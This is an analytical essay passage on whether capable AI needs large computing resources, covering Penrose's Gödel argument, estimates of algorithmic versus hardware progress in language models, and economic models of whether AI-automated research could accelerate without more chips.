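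A digital computer can calculate what a neuromorphic or analog chip will do as accurately as anyone needs. It can also simulate a quantum computer, although the time required by the best known methods generally grows exponentially with that machine's size. The choice of hardware is therefore a matter of speed, memory and energy, which can decide whether a project is practical, as they did for neural networks in the 1980s. Anyone who claims that no digital computer will ever be intelligent has to argue that the brain does something no program can calculate.

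### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes that argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. He builds on a 1959 paper by the philosopher John Lucas, who started from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which derive statements from a list of assumptions by rules that a computer could apply. For any such system F that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved it, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

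Penrose applies this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a program F can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians reason soundly, so F never proves anything false and must be consistent.
3. F therefore cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
4. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
5. They can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the starting assumption.

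Roger Penrose concludes that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. Since computers can, as far as anyone knows, simulate the established laws of physics, he infers that the brain relies on undiscovered physics. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff place this physics in the collapse of quantum states inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in the brain's cells. On this view, an ordinary quantum computer could not reproduce that understanding either, because a digital computer can simulate one.

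Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, usually because of the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and F can prove this itself. To conclude that the statement is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. A program that captured all of human mathematics would probably be so complicated that they could not check its consistency, or even recognize the program as a description of their own reasoning. Respected mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

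Penrose replies that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that their reasoning is sound in principle. In his second book, he adds a version of the argument in which a reasoner supposes that it is F and works out what follows. The philosopher David Chalmers answers that the contradiction comes from assuming that a reasoner can know it is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

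Turing had already suggested another reply in the 1940s, that theorems like Gödel's do not imply any limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not meant to be infallible. A program that guesses, makes mistakes (as language models do) and revises its answers need not have a consistent set of outputs, so the theorem does not stop it from matching a mathematician who works the same way.

The proposed physics is also doubtful. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the required quantum states would break down in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the assumptions behind Tegmark's figure.

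### What machine proofs show

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By August 2026, some mathematicians were crediting AI with substantial contributions to their research. These results are strong evidence against Penrose's view if it is read to mean that digital computers could not do original mathematics.

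Penrose argues that no program can establish *everything* human mathematicians can, and any list of AI models' mathematical successes is compatible with that claim. A defender of Penrose could add that the models learned from proofs people had written and so relied on human insight.

Nobody has found a class of statements that mathematicians can reliably settle and no program can. Mathematicians accept the Gödel statement of a familiar system because they believe the system is consistent. A program can add the same assumption and prove the same statement. Even if Penrose were right, his argument would establish only that programs fall short of mathematicians somewhere in mathematics. It gives no particular reason to expect digital computers to fail at engineering, biology or AI research.

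### Searle's argument is about understanding

People sometimes cite the philosopher John Searle for the same conclusion, but his 1980 argument is about whether a computer understands, not how well it performs. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to match the symbols and copy out answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that the man does not understand a word, and that neither would a computer running the same program. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and room understands Chinese.

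Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, so in that sense he too believed that the material matters. But his thought experiment assumes that the program answers perfectly, and therefore sets no limit on what a digital computer can do. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect a computer to translate Chinese better than any person.

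## How much past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

People who hold these four views disagree about five factual questions. How much past progress came from more computing, and how much from better methods? Could AI research speed up on a fixed stock of chips? What have developers with little hardware built? How long can the supply of chips, memory and power keep growing? And how far are today's machines from physical limits?

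People who think advanced AI could be built on small computers can point out that training methods have become thousands of times more efficient. Those who think it requires large amounts of compute can answer that developers found those methods while their computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year. The two sides disagree about whether the methods would have helped as much without that growth.

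### Measuring a method in units of compute

Studies measure algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models in 2020 and measured how much compute each needed to perform as well as AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is the figure Ngo quoted to Yudkowsky. It halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have improved hardware about 11-fold in the same time.

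The share of past progress attributed to algorithms rather than hardware depends on the performance target used to measure it. Better methods look less important when the target is easy, because an early model can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better methods account for nearly all of the measured progress.

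*Algorithmic progress in language models* used statistics instead of rebuilding old models. It fitted a modified Chinchilla formula to results from hundreds of language models. The modified formula treats a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has, and both bonuses grow at a constant rate. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, falling about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

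Training compute grew by about seven powers of ten over roughly the same period. "Effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew by more than eleven powers of ten. Algorithms accounted for 4.3 of those, a little under 40%.

This split assumes that better algorithms help every model of a given year equally, regardless of size. The two causes are also hard to separate in the data because later models tend to be both larger and better designed. Parker Whitfill, an economist now at METR, argued in 2025 that correcting for this overlap might cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

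### Taking a Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

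The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalization, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range. Newer designs apply it before each operation instead of after. A training procedure that adapts the step size for each weight gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights. A newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer formula for the neurons' output gave 1.17. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

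The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the individual gains. When the researchers reverted four components at once, multiplying the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33-fold. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before Transformers, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured 7.9-fold. These measurements come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual runs give gains of 2.7 and 5.9, respectively, still well below the products.

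Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the other parts. Swapping one part at a time would then exaggerate how much each part had improved.

Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. They assumed a gain of 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which, like V4-Pro, use only some of their parameters for each token. They put the gain from better data at about 3 times, and from better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.6 times. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

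*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any model size together gave a gain of about 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up attention without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so part of that gain probably comes from better hardware utilization.

### An advantage that grows with scale

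Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the missing gains appear only when models get larger. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a power law to the reducible error of each:

- LSTM: error proportional to compute^(−0.067)
- Transformer: error proportional to compute^(−0.093)

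Ten times more compute removes 14% of the LSTM's reducible error and 19% of the Transformer's. Both figures are lower than Chinchilla's, which came from different text and a different tokenizer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At these rates, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold.

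An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute in this way. Most of the other improvements were not scale-dependent. A Transformer with the older components had nearly the same slope as the modern one, 0.089, so the newer components help about equally at every size tested.

By the researchers' calculation, the switch from Kaplan's split of compute to Hoffmann's is also scale-dependent. They extended both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023:

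| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

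At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the gain from algorithms over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give. For models that small, hardware may have improved faster than algorithms.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The researchers directly measured the advantage increasing from 7.9 to 29, so its growth is better established than its size at the frontier. But their largest Transformer run used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain, originally 22,000, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

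The result also depends on one LSTM baseline with a single layer. A two-layer version did worse, but few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and the Transformer has had years of careful tuning, so better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought far inferior for training Transformers until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the difference. The training texts may bias the result the other way, because they were only 128 tokens long and gave the Transformer little chance to use its ability to look back at distant words.

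The 3.7 figure for the training split is partly hypothetical because many developers never published how they divided their compute. It also relies on the constants originally printed for the Chinchilla formula, which fit the data poorly.

At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolated advantage of the Transformer is a factor of about 77. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a different method and attributes a gain of about 60 times to the same change, which gives the extrapolation some support.

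Counting FLOP also leaves out how well an architecture suits the hardware. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, but a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits a GPU. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM was therefore probably larger in practice than these figures suggest, and the additional lead is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

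### Fast against one baseline, flat against another

If the gain from an algorithmic improvement depends on scale, algorithmic progress has no single rate. Suppose a developer adopts a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts and for five years changes only the training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. A gain that began at 1,000 would reach 1,630 after one year and about 11,500 after five. The gain over a Transformer without a mixture of experts would stay at 2 throughout. An analyst who used the LSTM as a baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress over the five years, even though nobody had discovered anything new.

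The "40% from algorithms" figure has the same problem. Some of the gain attributed to new inventions may have been the growing benefit of running one old invention, the Transformer, on more compute. Some of the gain attributed to compute also depended on the Transformer, because an LSTM would have benefited much less from the extra compute. The Transformer and the compute produced that part of the gain together, so there is no correct way to divide the credit.

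### Estimates from recent models

Newer studies measure capability with benchmarks instead of loss, and most find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 on average, using families of Meta's Llama models whose members share a training method but differ in size. They found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

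The estimated yearly gain is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

In the same study, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year at constant training compute, but it rose by 0.55 at the frontier, where compute was also growing. This suggests that better methods account for slightly more than half of recent progress, although the uncertainty range runs from a fifth to nine-tenths.

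The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at the time of their release.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, reconstructed against an LSTM | 2.1-fold |
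| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, most efficient models | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the difference is that benchmark scores include the effects of post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Spread over two years, that would be a gain of about threefold a year. But some of this apparent gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

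Estimates also depend on which models are included. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods or distill a stronger model, options the first developer to reach that capability didn't have. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, and their estimate still rose from 6 to 9 when they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

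Critics add that newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author replied that some capability levels still showed steep declines without the disputed models. A critic converted these to declines of 16- to 26-fold a year and found them plausible, if slightly high, for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but still considered the headline figure an overestimate.

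The choice of statistical method can affect the estimate as much as the data. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with a known training compute, instead of from model families that share a recipe, the yearly gain fell to between 2.7 and 3.5. That approach probably overstates the effect of compute, because the larger models also tended to use better methods. When they searched directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, the median was about 10, but results ranged from 2 to 400.

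A few other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They agree closely, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is inferred from falling prices. Bengio and colleagues also give threefold a year for language models, and note that the studies cannot rule out any rate from twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts the gain at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

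Threefold to sixfold a year seems the most relevant range for algorithmic progress at the frontier, since the higher figures mostly describe catching up with it. Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, and cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 of that. Simply multiplying these factors implies that better chips supplied roughly a tenth of the growth in effective compute, while bigger budgets and better methods supplied the rest in roughly equal parts. This crude arithmetic ignores how the Transformer's advantage depends on scale.

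### Better data counted as better algorithms

Epoch AI thinks most of the gain attributed to better methods could come from higher-quality training data. A developer who removes junk from a collection of web pages can reach the same score with less compute, and every study in the table that relies on benchmarks would count this as algorithmic progress.

The evidence on how much improvements in data have helped is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a large 2024 comparison whose creators claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own new collection. Most of the older web collections in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other.

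Better data can also take compute to produce, since developers now use existing models to write training material for new ones. Ho and colleagues point out that a model's final training run doesn't include this compute. Some apparent savings from better methods may therefore be compute that wasn't counted.

### If compute stopped growing

The past record is compatible with very different futures. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mainly about whether AI can accelerate its own development, compare two simple formulas in an appendix. In both, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual formula multiplies them:

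capability = A × T

The alternative is an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Invented numbers show the difference:

| | Starting point | Better algorithms only | Better algorithms and more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T | 10 | 10 | 100 |
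| A × T | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| min(A, T) × T | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Under the usual formula, algorithmic discoveries could improve capability a hundredfold with compute held fixed, but under the alternative they would have no effect until someone bought more chips.

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency (A) directly. Analysts usually calculate it by dividing capability by compute (T), much as economists credit productivity with growth they can't otherwise explain. If the alternative formula were true and algorithms were already ahead of compute, capability would equal T². An analyst who divided that by T would find that efficiency had grown as fast as compute, even if algorithms hadn't improved. A long period in which compute and capability rise together therefore can't show which formula is right.

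Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results show conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. That is fair for the change from LSTMs to Transformers within the range Gundlach's team measured, but too strong for the history as a whole, where the evidence is a long extrapolation. The alternative formula doesn't fit perfectly either, because some inventions clearly help at any scale. The truth is probably between the two formulas, so capability would keep rising on a fixed stock of compute, but more slowly than the historical rate suggests.

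Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers could do if compute were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues add that the field may have found algorithms suited to large scale because it was scaling up. Developers who expect ten times more compute next year have little reason to look for methods that work especially well with little compute. This would be another hardware lottery. In a lasting shortage, researchers might turn to methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as some university groups already do.

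Josephson uses multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, to show how scale can affect which ideas researchers notice. The method reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only when models grew. Gundlach and colleagues worry that some inventions might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a group without large machines would discard them.

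Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, objects that researchers can often extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can use hundreds of advanced GPUs, far more than most researchers have. Both points could be true if researchers can tell at medium scale whether a promising method works.

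### A test at several scales

An experiment could distinguish between the two formulas. Researchers would take complete training recipes from several years, such as 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2026, and train models with each using several amounts of compute, perhaps 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. They would tune every recipe separately for each amount, so that poor settings didn't put older methods at a disadvantage, and give all the models the same tests. Repeating the experiment with identical training text would show how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from better algorithms.

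If a newer algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, the gains from algorithms and compute multiply, and better algorithms should keep raising capability on a fixed stock of chips. If the savings grow with the budget, part of past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Ho and colleagues wanted to compare gains at different budgets but had too few suitable models. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales, among other data.

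A large developer has enough compute to run the test. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s needs about three years for a run of 10²² FLOP, so 100 such chips could finish it in under two weeks. Tuning would multiply the total compute, but if the largest budget were 10²² FLOP, the largest run would use about a thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed for pre-training alone. With a largest budget of 10²¹ FLOP, it would use less.

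Testing whether the field neglected small-scale methods because it was scaling up would take more than comparing old recipes. Someone would have to give a strong team a fixed, modest training budget for several years and reward only improvements within it. Efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP has improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, while few people were trying to improve it. If a dedicated team did much better, that would suggest that progress on small budgets was slow because of neglect, and it would strengthen the case for capable AI on modest hardware.

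## Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

AI systems could do AI research themselves with a fixed supply of chips. If a model found a better algorithm, its developer could use the algorithm to train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model could look for the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In the version relevant here, all the gains come from software, and the process runs on hardware that developers already own.

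The main objection is that new ideas need testing. Researchers usually can't tell whether a change to a model will help until they train a trial version, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If experiments already keep a company's chips busy, adding AI systems as researchers may produce more ideas without letting the company test many more of them. Those systems also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

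### Two paths of feedback

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human staff, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all of AI research would not guarantee it, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Their basic model measures the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency affects new discoveries in two ways. The direct path runs from old discoveries to new ones, since past work gives researchers better tools but also uses up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity of this path is well below one. The other path runs through AI: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of the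 elasticities of its two steps. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (efficiency to capability × capability to discovery) > 1

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement in efficiency divided by the existing level. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement must more than double for the growth rate to rise.

An example with invented numbers shows both sides of the threshold. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1%. The two cases differ only in how much capability helps discovery:

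| | Weaker feedback | Stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect through AI | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Total elasticity | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Time for the first doubling of efficiency | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time for the second | 14 months | 10 months |
| Time for the eleventh | 4 years | 3 months |

AI speeds up research in both cases, but in the first the growth rate still falls, only more slowly. In the second, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so at some point an elasticity would have to fall.

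Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may come in spurts because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. If two parts each account for half the cost, eliminating the cost of one only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's top speed can get at most twice as fast.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

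To apply the model to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors, which must exceed one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. They assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 on the ECI scale, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
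- The effect of capability on research is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.

The third factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

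They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

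Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the return was only about 4% per point. But they think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. In one of the studies they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If algorithms only double in efficiency each year, the threshold is about 24%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithmic progress is the same, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

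The 6.5 figure is also a problem because it comes from the effect of training compute on capability. The calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect, but this assumption fails for scale-dependent improvements when compute stops growing. The calibration shows which numbers matter, but its inputs are too uncertain to establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

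Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much limited compute for experiments constrains AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which describes how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below one, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research however many researchers there are.

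The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute matters a great deal when labor becomes abundant. If the two start with equal weight in the formula, and AI then multiplies research labor a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 35-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, slightly less than doubles at 0.5, and doesn't rise at all at zero.

AI research might speed up without more chips if more labor led to better ideas and more carefully designed experiments, so that researchers learned more from each one. But someone eventually has to test whether an idea works in a large model, and thinking may not be able to replace that test.

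Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined headcounts, wages, GPU rental prices and estimates of training compute to see how each company's mix of labor and compute changed with their relative prices. They analyzed the data in two ways:

| What counts as the second input | Change in its price relative to wages | Estimated elasticity |
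|---|---|---|
| Raw research compute | Fell sharply | 2.58 |
| Experiments near the size of a frontier model | Rose | −0.10 |

In the first analysis, compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if they could easily replace labor with compute. In the second, each experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Wages still fell as a share of spending, which suggests that companies could not replace the costly experiments with people. The second analysis's estimated elasticity is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing.

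Neither result is solid. The two economists had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run constant in their data, which is a serious problem for an analysis of how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumed ratio also looks very different from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final runs. Getting the ratio wrong would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, but both would be distorted if it changed over time.

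The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when the researchers use only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

Which of the two analyses is right depends on how large research experiments need to be. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, raw compute is the better measure, and AI researchers could get a lot out of existing chips. If experiments have to grow as frontier models do, the second analysis is closer to the truth. Davidson and Josephson also disagree about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

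### The case for a software-driven acceleration

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a future system that can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next model. They ask how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of progress provides more than enough AI labor for the next, and progress accelerates without new chips.

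They infer from past progress that the answer is plausibly above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists central estimates from other studies of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The evidence leans towards acceleration, but most of the ranges around these estimates include values below one.

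Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles, which are that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments use a lot of compute. They respond that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both. If efficiency rises tenfold, a company can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, so it can finish the training run sooner or do ten such runs.

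Efficiency gains let a company run more experiments on the same chips if it keeps testing ideas on models of the same capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that these gains don't change the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run, because they apply equally to research runs and the final training run. A company that uses its whole gain to train a better model still needs as many chips and as much time for each full-sized test. It could run smaller tests or advance the frontier more slowly, but either would give up part of the gain.

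Past returns may also overstate what labor can do alone. Companies added experimental compute while they were hiring, and some of the discoveries probably depended on it. Cunningham and colleagues include this compute in research effort, whereas a calculation that counts only staff attributes all the discoveries to labor.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, drops the assumption that AI can already do all of the research. In this model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do and on how much work it gets from each unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, the remaining human tasks slow the research down. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them.

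Each kind of progress needs a return above one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, both returns exceeded one 49% of the time, and efficiency had the lower return 80% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence.

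The estimate for the range of tasks is probably too high. It uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to represent AI research, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. After five doublings, people would do about 1% of the original work. But a lot of research is harder to score than METR's tasks. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection that experiments will hold research back. On the other hand, it also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing which ideas to test, so that research needs fewer experiments.

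### What AI companies measure in their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The results depend heavily on what they measure:

| Measure at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times as many |
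| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times as high |
| Company's estimate of its overall research speed, August 2026 | significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| METR's estimate of progress on well-specified tasks, autumn 2026 | about twice the earlier pace |

The third figure comes from the company's August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It is compatible with the eightfold increase in code because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes less than 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the limiting step at the company.

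Staff surveys are the weakest of these measures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In July 2025, METR reported that AI tools from early that year had slowed experienced programmers down.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic is better evidence, although it also relied on the company's data and interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR compared the company's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 2, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Most of the benefit came from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet independently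 make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

This is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed. Faster growth in training compute was ruled out, but it is unclear how much of the progress depended on compute continuing to grow. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, for example because of chip or energy shortages. But in the company's scenario where AI builds its own successors, compute would determine how fast that happens, according to gentic.news.

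OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). The 100-fold rise in its coding models' share of research compute suggests that OpenAI finds them useful, but doesn't measure what they discover. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and claims about their research speed can influence investors and regulators.

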